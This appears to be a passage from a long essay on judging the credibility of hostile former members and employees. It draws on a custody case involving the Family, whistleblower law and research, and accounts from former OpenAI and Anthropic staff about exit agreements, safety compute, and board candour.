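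Ward came to believe her. When she described a man's abuse of her friend, she said she had not seen it herself. When she was given the chance to accuse him of abusing her too, she said at once that he had not. Her account of an exorcism was so extreme that Ward began to think it could not all be true. Much later in the case, he read the Family's own account, apparently the transcript of a recording, and found that she had been moderate in describing what they did to her.

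Another former member, KJ, fit Wilson's description of the apostate very closely. She broke down in court, she was very angry, and Ward thought she was campaigning against the Family to ease her conscience. He assumed that she painted the group as black as she could, but wrote that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black". Her evidence was full of detail that didn't sound invented or borrowed. She passed up many chances to make the Family look worse and gave credit to SF, who was testifying for the other side.

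Ward was more cautious about two other witnesses for the grandmother. MP, whose family had campaigned against the group in the media, seemed to him as determined to give a distorted picture as SF was to see life too favourably. RD sometimes lapsed into "unconvincing histrionics". Ward accepted the general drift of RD's evidence, much of which later events confirmed, but he looked for corroboration.

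Kent and Swanson wrongly infer that RD was a current member of the Family from Ward's description of him as one of the plaintiff's witnesses. The plaintiff was the grandmother, so RD testified on the same side as the former members. As a result, they count his histrionics against people who stayed, and name only MP as a leaver who may have exaggerated. Of the four witnesses for the grandmother whom they discuss, Ward was impressed by two and wary of two. Ward still accepted most of what RD said, so the mistake weakens their case but doesn't overturn it.

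### What Ward's tests are worth

Ward's best test was whether a story matched the group's own records. MB had no control over the Family's account of the exorcism, and the Family had no reason to make it support her.

Refusing to exaggerate is also good evidence of honesty. A witness trying to do the most damage would probably have accused the man of abusing her too. A clever liar might hold back to look honest, but she would have to spot the opportunity while giving evidence. Giving an opponent credit is a weaker sign, because a witness gives up little by doing it.

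Detail is even weaker evidence unless someone can check it, as Curveball's stories showed. It is more useful for the narrower purpose of judging whether someone is describing their own experiences or other people's, which is how Ward used it with KJ.

Ward also relied on how people behaved. He wrote that one young member of the Family was shuffling his feet and lying, and noted that another kept clenching her fists. Most people are bad at detecting lies this way. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that they told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge who listens to a witness for days may do better, but people fidget in court for many reasons. Ward usually had documents or other witnesses to go on as well.

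### The members who lied

Members of the Family did much worse under these tests than former members did. Ward found that the Family had a "pervasive tendency" to be "economical with the truth". One member swore in 1992 that an allegation about sexual videos was completely untrue, but the grandmother then produced the tapes. EM, who had important responsibilities for children, admitted she would lie to protect them, and Ward found she sometimes did. He still thought her an essentially sincere woman who could not believe she had done harm.

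Two of the young members seem to have lied out of shame or fear. For a video intended for an Australian court, an interviewer asked children in a Danish home whether they had heard of silence restriction, a punishment that forbade a child to speak. One boy who had been punished this way kept quiet, and later told Ward he had been embarrassed. Another told the Australian court he was happy, although he wanted to leave and could not face telling the leaders.

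But the Family is a poor guide to the usual honesty of people who stay in a group. One of its publications, *Deceivers Yet True*, taught members that they could lie to protect its work. A group without such a doctrine might well have produced more truthful witnesses.

### Why the grandmother still lost

Ward found that members of the Family, including its top leaders, had sexually abused minors and beaten children severely. He still left the boy with his mother because he accepted that the group had given up these practices. Fowler reports in *Grandmother loses battle for 'child of God'* that the mother had to educate him properly, protect him from corporal punishment and isolation, and let him see his grandmother. The leaders also had to acknowledge Berg's responsibility for the abuse, and one of them, Steven Kelly, wrote to the judge that Berg "must bear responsibility for that harm".

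A 19-year-old former member who had testified told Fowler she was furious because the group had not changed "in their hearts". She had received £5,000 in compensation for sexual abuse by members, according to the Independent's *Family behind closed doors*. She knew a great deal about what the Family had done when she was a child, but she had left seven years earlier, whereas social workers and psychiatrists had recently visited the commune where the boy lived. Ward could therefore believe what the former members said about the past without accepting their view of the present.

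The young woman also reasonably asked why anyone should believe people who had hidden so much for so long. The wiki entry quotes a 1992 internal text in which Karen Zerby, a leader of the group, wrote that "we're acting like we believe what we did was wrong". This is strong evidence that the later apology was insincere. But in the same passage she wrote that members had changed and "stopped doing it", which supports Ward's finding about their conduct. Both points matter to a child's safety, because people who have stopped a practice but see nothing wrong with it may go back to it.

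### Comparing witnesses in different positions

Lewis Carter, who studied the Rajneesh commune, favoured cross-checking accounts from sources in different positions. In *Carriers of Tales* (1998), he discussed how to assess what apostates and other outsiders say about a group.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI company skipped a safety test. She could ask an angry former tester, a former tester with no grudge, the manager and an outside contractor. She would first work out what each of them could have seen and what each would like to be true. If the angry tester and the manager both say that the test ended after six days, she can provisionally accept that, because they are unlikely to share a bias. If they disagree about why it ended, she knows to look for emails about that decision.

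This is a better check than comparing former members' stories only with one another, as Robert Balch suggested, since those stories may already have converged. It also avoids assuming that the truth lies between two opposing accounts. Ward placed the truth somewhere between MP and SF. That may have been right about the general atmosphere, but the tapes showed that one side was correct about the sexual videos.

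### The Gentle Wind Project

The other lawsuit that Kent and Swanson cite in arguing against Wilson concerns the Gentle Wind Project, a quasi-religious group in Maine that sold "healing instruments" it claimed would improve people's mental and emotional health. Jim Bergin and Judy Garvey left after 17 years and wrote online that the group had misused money and had not done the scientific studies it boasted of. The group sued them in 2004 under a law against organised crime. After a court dismissed that case, the group sued again for defamation. One of the group's leaders had said he believed Garvey had schizophrenia. When a lawyer asked whether he was qualified to make that diagnosis, he replied that he felt "angry and hurt".

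Maine's attorney general also took the group to court. In August 2006 its leaders agreed to a decree finding that they had misrepresented the instruments as scientifically tested and proven, lent charitable funds to an officer's brother, and failed to keep proper records. Two months later the group settled with Bergin and Garvey and let their website stay up.

Kent and Swanson think the settlement strongly suggests the critics were right, but people also settle because lawsuits are expensive. The decree is much better evidence, and it supports what Bergin and Garvey said about testing and money, though it does not resolve their claim that the group had manipulated people.

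The two cases show that courts can sometimes confirm what hostile leavers say, which is a good argument against excluding their accounts. But Kent and Swanson chose both cases, so we can't infer from these cases how often hostile leavers are right.

### Anonymous former employees in securities cases

Unlike Ward, who could watch witnesses answer questions, American judges in securities cases often have to decide whether to take a former employee seriously before anyone has questioned him under oath, and without knowing his name. Under a 1995 law, shareholders who accuse a company of fraud must set out detailed facts before they can demand its documents. Their lawyers therefore interview former employees and quote them in the complaint as "confidential witnesses".

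In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a case about a clothing retailer's inventory, a federal appeals court held that shareholders need not name their confidential sources. But they must describe them well enough to make it probable that someone in that job would know the facts in question. In *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc* (2009), another appeals court added that the witness's account must itself suggest that the defendants acted knowingly or recklessly. The court gave little weight to witnesses who had not worked at the company at the relevant time or who were repeating what others had told them.

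The court in *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007) was more suspicious, saying that judges should usually discount anonymous sources steeply because they might have "axes to grind", be lying, or not exist. A year later, in *Makor v. Tellabs*, the same court accepted a complaint that relied on many anonymous sources whose jobs had put them in a position to know the facts first-hand.

These rules mainly concern what a witness could know, and a grudge does not disqualify anyone. That seems sensible, since a complaint is much stronger evidence when it comes from someone in a position to know.

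Lawyers may misreport what a witness said even when they describe the witness's job well. In a case against Lockheed Martin, several confidential witnesses denied saying what the complaint attributed to them, so Judge Jed Rakoff had them testify. He concluded in 2013 that the shareholders' investigator had lured some of them into stating guesses as facts. He also thought some had then felt pressured into denying things they had said. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a retraction is truer than the original statement.

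### How often whistleblowers turn out to be right

Research on corporate whistleblowers comes closer to measuring false accusations than the surveys of religious leavers did, but not very close. Annual benchmarks from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines for employers, show that in recent years employers have substantiated somewhat over 40% of the reports they investigated, and a higher share of those from people who gave their names.

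This figure does not show that more than half of whistleblowers are wrong. The employer is judging a complaint about itself, and it may fail to substantiate a true report because nobody kept a record. Many of the reports are about matters such as harassment, which may be easier or harder to confirm than a skipped safety test. Most people who use these hotlines also still work for the employer, so the figure is weak evidence about former employees.

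*Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) compared companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial misconduct with similar companies that had not been accused. The accused companies were more likely to restate their earnings later and to face shareholder lawsuits. The restatements are decent evidence that some of the accusations were true, because a company that restates its earnings admits its accounts were wrong. The lawsuits are weaker evidence, because the accusations may have prompted them. Journalists had also probably ignored the least believable accusations, so the study does not show how reliable a typical one is.

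Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that regulators would miss many frauds without employees, and that money encourages employees to speak. But the study started with frauds that had already come to light, so it leaves out accusations that came to nothing, as Beit-Hallahmi's list of religious disasters does.

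### Protecting a speaker without believing the claim

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. Its preamble says their motives should be irrelevant to whether they are protected.

Britain reached a similar position in 2013. Its 1998 law had required whistleblowers to act in good faith, and in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004) the Court of Appeal held that a worker could lose protection if she acted mainly out of personal antagonism, even if she reasonably believed what she said. Parliament replaced that condition with a requirement that the worker reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. A tribunal can still cut her compensation by up to 25% if she acted in bad faith.

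These laws determine whether an employer may punish someone for speaking, and they deliberately protect people who make honest mistakes. A tribunal could rule that a company should not have dismissed an engineer for reporting a skipped test, even if the company had run the test. The ruling would be some evidence for her claim, because the tribunal must have thought she had reasonable grounds for it. But a journalist cannot infer that a claim is true because the law protected the person who made it, or false because it did not.

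### What the law offers AI staff

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most computationally demanding AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously internally.

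The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and made his case on X, and either fact would probably have excluded him. California's older whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law.

In Europe the directive covers former workers as well as current ones. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, and said that from 2 August 2026 the directive would protect people who report them. People who go public can also qualify for protection, for example if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

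Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covers contractors as well as employees and prevents companies from using contracts to make people give up their rights under it. It also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if no law has been broken. This would help with worries like Coxon's, since many of them concern conduct that may be legal.

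Protection makes it easier for people to speak, but someone still has to check what they say. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has some of the powers needed to do this. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

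With these powers, the agency can compare a former employee's story with incident records and executives' sworn testimony. Private lawsuits can also produce sworn evidence, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has done. But an organization may not hand over every document it is told to produce. Ward tried and failed to obtain a document that he believed was in the Family's computers, and came to suspect that the group was withholding records. Even a former insider who is too bitter for her opinions to be trusted can help an investigator here, because she may know which records to ask for.

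## Whether an AI company is enough like a religious movement for the argument to apply

A judge can apply Ward's tests to any witness, but Bryan Wilson based his argument for distrust specifically on what "investigators into minority religions" had come to think about apostates' motives. AI companies pay their staff well, and competitors are keen to hire people who leave. Wilson's argument applies to these companies only if whatever distorts the accounts of people who leave religions also affects their former staff.

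In 1998 the sociologist David Bromley proposed a scheme that covers both companies and religious movements. It sorts organisations by how closely their interests match those of the organisations around them, and describes how people typically leave each kind in a dispute. *Ex-Mormon Narratives and Pastoral Apologetics*, an article about people who leave the Mormon church, quotes the scheme at length.

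| Organisation | Standing in society | Examples | Who leaves in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiant | Broad trust, few opponents | Mainline churches, colleges, medical bodies | Defector |
| Contestant | Both allies and opponents, formal regulation | Mostly profit-making companies | Whistleblower |
| Subversive | Almost no legitimacy, constant opposition | Controversial new religions, radical political movements | Apostate |

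The roles differ mainly because some organisations can control a dispute better than others. People trust an allegiant organisation, so it can settle matters privately. The defector negotiates her exit with its leaders, and the story they agree on puts most of the blame on her. A contestant organisation is used to public quarrels, and a member with a complaint can take it to a regulator. The whistleblower's story centres on evidence that the organisation broke particular rules, and it presents her as having tried every internal channel first and having nothing to gain.

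A subversive organisation has so many enemies that anyone who leaves it can easily find allies. These allies will want to know why she belonged, and Bromley thought they would press her to settle on an explanation they could accept. The usual explanation is a captivity story, in which the group overpowered an innocent person who eventually escaped. This is close to what Wilson called an atrocity story.

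Most people who leave any organisation do so without a dispute. Introvigne calls them ordinary leave-takers, and put 71.6% of his New Acropolis respondents in this category.

### Conduct or reputation

Kent and Swanson trace the sociologists' idea of the apostate to the German philosopher Max Scheler, who in 1915 described a man living only "in the struggle against the old faith". Scheler thought a man's own attitude made him an apostate. Bromley, who got the idea from an article that quoted Scheler, made the role depend on the organisation's reputation as well.

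Suppose two bookkeepers resign and tell a newspaper that their leaders took money from the accounts. One worked for a bank, and the other for a sect that her neighbours already feared. Bromley's scheme would lead us to expect the first to be a whistleblower and the second an apostate, although both did the same thing. If an evaluator distrusts the sect's bookkeeper because she is an apostate, the sect's bad reputation has made a witness against it less credible.

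A better reason to be warier of the former member of a religious movement is that a group with many enemies has a large audience for damning stories, so false ones may be more common. But this reason has nothing to do with religion, and it would also apply to a company whose enemies were as eager for such stories.

Reputations can also change quickly. After a failed coup, the Turkish state cracked down on the Gulen movement, an Islamic movement. *Leaving the Gulen Movement After 2016*, a conference paper, argues that belonging became so risky that doubts about doctrine often cannot fully explain why people left. Kent and Swanson complain that Bromley's scheme ignores whether apostates' stories are accurate. They are right, so an evaluator cannot use the label "apostate" as evidence against what someone says.

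### Where an AI company falls

By Bromley's criteria an AI company is a contestant organisation, since it seeks profit and has both powerful friends and powerful critics. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, complaining about his "alarmist approach" to AI. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno also noted in the letter that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, which a group with almost no legitimacy would not attract.

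Some campaigners regard the companies much as anti-cult activists regarded the Unification Church. *Ex-Mormon Narratives* points out that an organisation can have different standing with different audiences. A former Anthropic employee who goes to a regulator will mostly face questions about rules and records. If she goes to campaigners who want her old employer to stop, they may be more interested in hearing that its leaders are reckless.

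Jacob Coxon doesn't fit Bromley's description of an apostate, since he told no story of capture and escape. He isn't a typical whistleblower either, because he offered no evidence of a broken rule.

Other people who left AI companies are just as hard to classify. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes several who left within a week of one another in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and published a newspaper article opposing its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Two co-founders of xAI posted amicable farewells. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril" and said he would study poetry. Hitzig comes closest to a whistleblower, but the plan she criticised was presumably legal. In Tech Brew's account, none of the four described leaving as an escape.

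### What the two have in common

The best argument for the comparison is that some people join AI companies for a mission as well as a salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, said he had hoped it would invest much more in safety research as its systems improved. OpenAI had a seven-person team to keep its work true to its founding mission, but dissolved it in February 2026. Someone who joined a company to protect humanity and now thinks it endangers humanity has to explain the two things that Wilson said an apostate must explain, whereas someone who leaves a supermarket chain hardly needs to explain why she worked there.

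Staff also form close ties. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that Sutskever was his friend and had officiated at his civil ceremony (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI*). But close ties do not always make people who leave harsher. Kokotajlo ended his public criticism of OpenAI by telling his former colleagues that he had "much love and respect" for them. People may also soften what they say about a company to avoid hurting friends who still work there.

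Guilt is probably a stronger source of bias. Lord Justice Ward suspected that one angry former member of the Family was campaigning to ease her conscience. A researcher who spent years making AI more capable might do the same. The researcher could exaggerate the danger to make the warning seem to atone for the work, or exaggerate how much managers hid to seem less at fault. An evaluator can check for the second by asking what the researcher knew at the time and did about it.

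Former insiders of AI companies also find people ready to welcome them. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups combined insider accounts with legal documents and press coverage to question OpenAI's commitment to safety. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were leaving for independent safety research. Benton had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" while he still worked at Anthropic, so that opinion cannot have come from his new colleagues.

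Benton's case points to a difference between AI companies and the religious movements. Anti-cult groups gave people who left those movements a vocabulary of brainwashing that members did not use, whereas people who stay at AI companies already talk about catastrophe. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that staff there and at its rivals had discussed "p(doom)", their estimated probability of disaster, "nonstop" and in public, with their leaders' support. Someone who talks this way after leaving may therefore have learned to do so at work rather than from the campaigners who welcomed her, though that would not make her account true.

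### Where the comparison fails

Religious communes rarely recorded the things former members complained about, whereas AI companies keep test results, emails and logs of what their models did. Many accusations against AI companies are also technical enough for these records to settle. If a former tester says a model failed an evaluation before release, an auditor can look up the score and perhaps run the evaluation again.

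Private papers can survive too. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers obtained Brockman's journal. OpenAI replied that Musk "cherry-picks" from it and that the surrounding entries give a different impression. A judge can read those entries, but most people evaluating insiders' accounts cannot obtain such records.

Many people who leave AI companies also keep their old beliefs and accuse the company of abandoning those beliefs. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike complained when he resigned that OpenAI had let safety slip. He did not say that he had been wrong to work on AI safety. Twelve former OpenAI employees made a similar argument in April 2025, in a brief they filed in Musk's case about the company's founding mission.

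Reformers are the closest religious parallel. *Ex-Mormon Narratives* describes Lavina Fielding Anderson and Janice Merrill Allred, whom the Mormon church excommunicated in the early 1990s. They published reports of abuse by church leaders, but they still accepted the church's fundamental claims and wanted to take full part in it. Wilson's argument applies less strongly to such people because they have only one change of heart to explain. They could still be unfair, since people are often harder on an ally who let them down than on a stranger.

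### What leavers stand to gain

Wilson complained that some apostates sold their stories to newspapers or turned them into books. A book contract could also tempt a former AI employee to dramatise, but a job at a rival company is a more obvious source of bias. One of the twelve who filed the brief, Todor Markov, had moved to Anthropic. In a declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), he called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in the company's exit agreements. Markov's work for a competitor is a reason to check what he said about Altman, but it cannot have changed the wording of the agreements.

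Musk has a much larger stake. He helped found OpenAI, left, started a competitor and then sued. OpenAI says he agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure, and that talks ended when it refused to give him full control. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that when Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers published the message to show his motive, but the judge did not let the jury hear about it. The message is good evidence that Musk wanted to hurt them, but it does not show whether OpenAI broke its promises to him.

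Money can also give leavers a reason to speak well of the company they left. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho the day after he started his own company. He was worried about his OpenAI equity, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth and could not yet be sold. Someone in his position would hurt his own interests by accusing OpenAI of recklessness.

### What companies and their staff stand to gain

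The people who stay have more money at stake than most of those who leave. The journalist Jim Wilson reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion (*AI liquidity*, 2026). Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $20 billion, perhaps as much as $30 billion, so he is also protecting his own fortune when he says that OpenAI has kept to its mission.

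Money may also have affected the best-known show of unity at an AI company. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the company's commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the employees' letter, later said there had been pressure to sign it. Many employees surely did want Altman back, but they also had so much money at stake, and some pressure to sign, that the number of signatures is weak evidence of what they thought of his record on safety.

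Legal risk affects what companies will say in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint quotes the companies' own statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Any lawyer who has read it will want executives to say less about slowing down. Moreno's letter gave Anthropic another reason for caution, since he asked how the company could invite Americans to invest in a product that might kill them. A company that responds blandly to a former insider's warning may be following legal advice, so an evaluator should not assume that its leaders disagree with the warning.

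### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI gave departing staff a strong reason not to criticise it. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked them since at least 2017 to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it or do anything else that might damage its finances or reputation. Anyone who broke the agreement faced unlimited liability for the resulting harm.

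If former employees refused to sign the agreement, OpenAI threatened to take back the equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, or to stop them from selling it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces parts of the reporting by Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the practice. She found that in two cases the papers expired after seven days. She also wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it, so a former employee who signed could not explain her silence.

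Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reproduces in full his later statement about leaving. According to the statement, the exit paperwork and his messages with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he did not sign it. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision. Time reports that the equity was worth about $2 million, and thezvi says it made up 85% of his family's net worth.

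OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before his first equity was due to vest. He says the company offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and that he too refused. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, which he disputes.

Piper's first article appeared in May 2024. Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he was embarrassed and that the clause should not have been in any document, adding, "i did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published some of the documents. Business Insider reported that one, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed incorporation papers for the entity that handled employees' equity, and those papers gave it the power to take equity back. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed restrictive documents.

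The signature does not prove that Altman lied, because chief executives sign many long documents they have not read closely. But he had the chance to learn about the power to take back equity, and his claim of ignorance needs more support than his own word. The documents confirmed what the former employees had said about the terms, so an evaluator who had dismissed those employees as bitter would have got this story wrong.

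OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. thezvi objected that OpenAI had only said it did not intend to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* found few former employees who had publicly confirmed their release.

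Because of the reversal, Kokotajlo's refusal may have cost him nothing. It is still strong evidence that he was sincere, since he expected to lose the money when he refused.

### Terms at other companies

Anthropic also routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said that it had never tied them to vested equity, that it had begun removing them in June, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. Anthropic's threat was therefore much milder than OpenAI's, but someone who accepts severance pay in exchange for silence withholds criticism just as much as someone who fears losing equity.

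In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by withholding vested equity. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company agreed that "rigorous debate" was needed, and Google declined to comment.

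Outsiders still know little about AI companies' exit terms, because the companies seldom publish them. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is mildly encouraging. He criticised OpenAI in front of millions of people while he still held equity in it, which would have been very expensive under the old agreement. But Ho's worries that summer show that a former employee's wealth can still depend on the company long after he leaves.

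### Who gets heard

Exit terms can make a company's critics look more extreme than they are. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company, and all ten think it is somewhat careless. Nine decide that saying so is not worth losing $2 million, so they sign an agreement not to criticize the company. The tenth thinks the company may kill everyone, so he refuses to sign and speaks publicly. The public hears only from him, and the company can point out that the other nine have not complained, although their silence is poor evidence when speaking would have meant losing $2 million.

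The people who sign probably include the moderate leavers whom Lewis Carter thought especially useful to researchers. A harsh penalty therefore silences some of the best witnesses and leaves those a sceptic like Wilson would most easily dismiss.

The old terms may have kept William Saunders quiet. He resigned from OpenAI's safety team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. In June, after OpenAI had promised to release former staff from their agreements, he signed the open letter under his own name. The timing supports this explanation, though he may have had other reasons for waiting.

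Removing the non-disparagement clauses does not free people to say everything. Kokotajlo took on no new obligations when he left, but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. Such agreements protect trade secrets, and companies have good reasons for them. Achiam thought the open letter went too far because it would in effect let safety staff decide for themselves when to disclose confidential information, which he considered dangerous.

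Under the existing arrangement, as Achiam described it, staff could warn about AI as much as they liked if they kept the company's secrets. A former insider can then predict disaster or call the culture careless, but she may not be able to publish the test result that made her think so. Confidentiality therefore steers public accounts towards forecasts and judgements of culture, which are the hardest claims to check. A regulator that can lawfully receive confidential material may get much better evidence from the same person than a journalist can.

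## How former insiders' claims about AI companies have fared when checked

Some former insiders have made claims specific enough for a journalist, a court or the company to check. It seems fair to call a claim confirmed if the company admitted it, or if a record or a neutral party supports it, and refuted if equally strong evidence contradicts it. A claim is disputed if the two sides contradict each other and the available evidence doesn't show which is right. It is uncheckable if nobody can say what evidence would settle it.

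### Bing in India

Daniel Kokotajlo made the claim that has held up best. In June 2024, two months after he left OpenAI, he told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft ran a 2022 test in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, which was supposed to approve such tests. Microsoft was testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, which some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, a model OpenAI had not yet released.

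Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this and said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Other evidence is consistent with this. In November 2022, months before the new Bing's public launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude Bing chatbot called Sidney. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts that an OpenAI employee asked a director whether the board knew about the breach in India, which Altman had not mentioned.

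Kokotajlo was only repeating what colleagues had told him, and he was campaigning against OpenAI's secrecy at the time. An evaluator who discounted his account as hearsay from someone with a grievance, and then read Microsoft's denial, would probably have dropped the matter. Microsoft's reversal did not settle his other claim, that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of Bing's strange behaviour.

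### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's job was to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the following May. Goldman and Kahn quote his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Lawfare quotes his narrower complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute".

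Leike had an obvious reason to blame the company, since he had argued with its leaders about priorities for some time and joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks. But Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Two years later, The New Yorker found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz* notes that the investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

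This supports Leike's narrower complaint well, but it has two weaknesses. The magazine's sources for the figure probably worked on the team or close to it, so they may not be independent of him. And OpenAI's promise covered four years, so it could have started at 2% and still kept the promise later. But it dissolved the team after ten months, so the team never got the rest. OpenAI could settle what the team received by publishing its usage records.

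John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike left, contradicted Leike's broader complaint. When he too moved to Anthropic, in August 2024, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Schulman may have been polite because he had friends and equity at OpenAI, or the leaders may have become more generous after Leike embarrassed them. Still, he had held nearly the same job as Leike and went to the same rival, so a grudge or a new employer cannot easily explain their disagreement.

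That month, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the staff working on the safety of future, more powerful systems. The departures he meant included those of Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and several others, and anyone can verify that they left. Schulman's letter shows why readers can infer little about people's reasons for leaving from a list of departures.

### Was Sam Altman honest with his board?

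When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. One of them, Helen Toner, gave some on a podcast six months later. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

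Securities filings confirm that Altman controlled the fund, an arrangement that OpenAI called temporary. They cannot show whether he told the directors, so an evaluator has to rely on the people who were in the meetings. Toner had strong reason to defend the board's decision because it led to the loss of her board seat.

OpenAI responded to her by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, the review found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust and that his conduct did not require his removal. This supports Altman less than it seems to, because someone can mislead a board without doing anything that obliges it to dismiss him. OpenAI published only a summary, and Tech Brew reports that the inquiry never produced a written report.

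Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, prepared memos for the other directors before the board dismissed Altman. One begins "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", followed by a list whose first item is "Lying". Days after the dismissal, Sutskever said that he regretted taking part, and he signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. This reversal may make him a weaker witness than his closeness to Altman and the timing of his memos would suggest.

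Sutskever's sworn deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit, taken in October 2025, further weakens the memos as evidence. He testified that most of his screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had believed what she told him and had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Treating Sutskever and Murati as two separate witnesses would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

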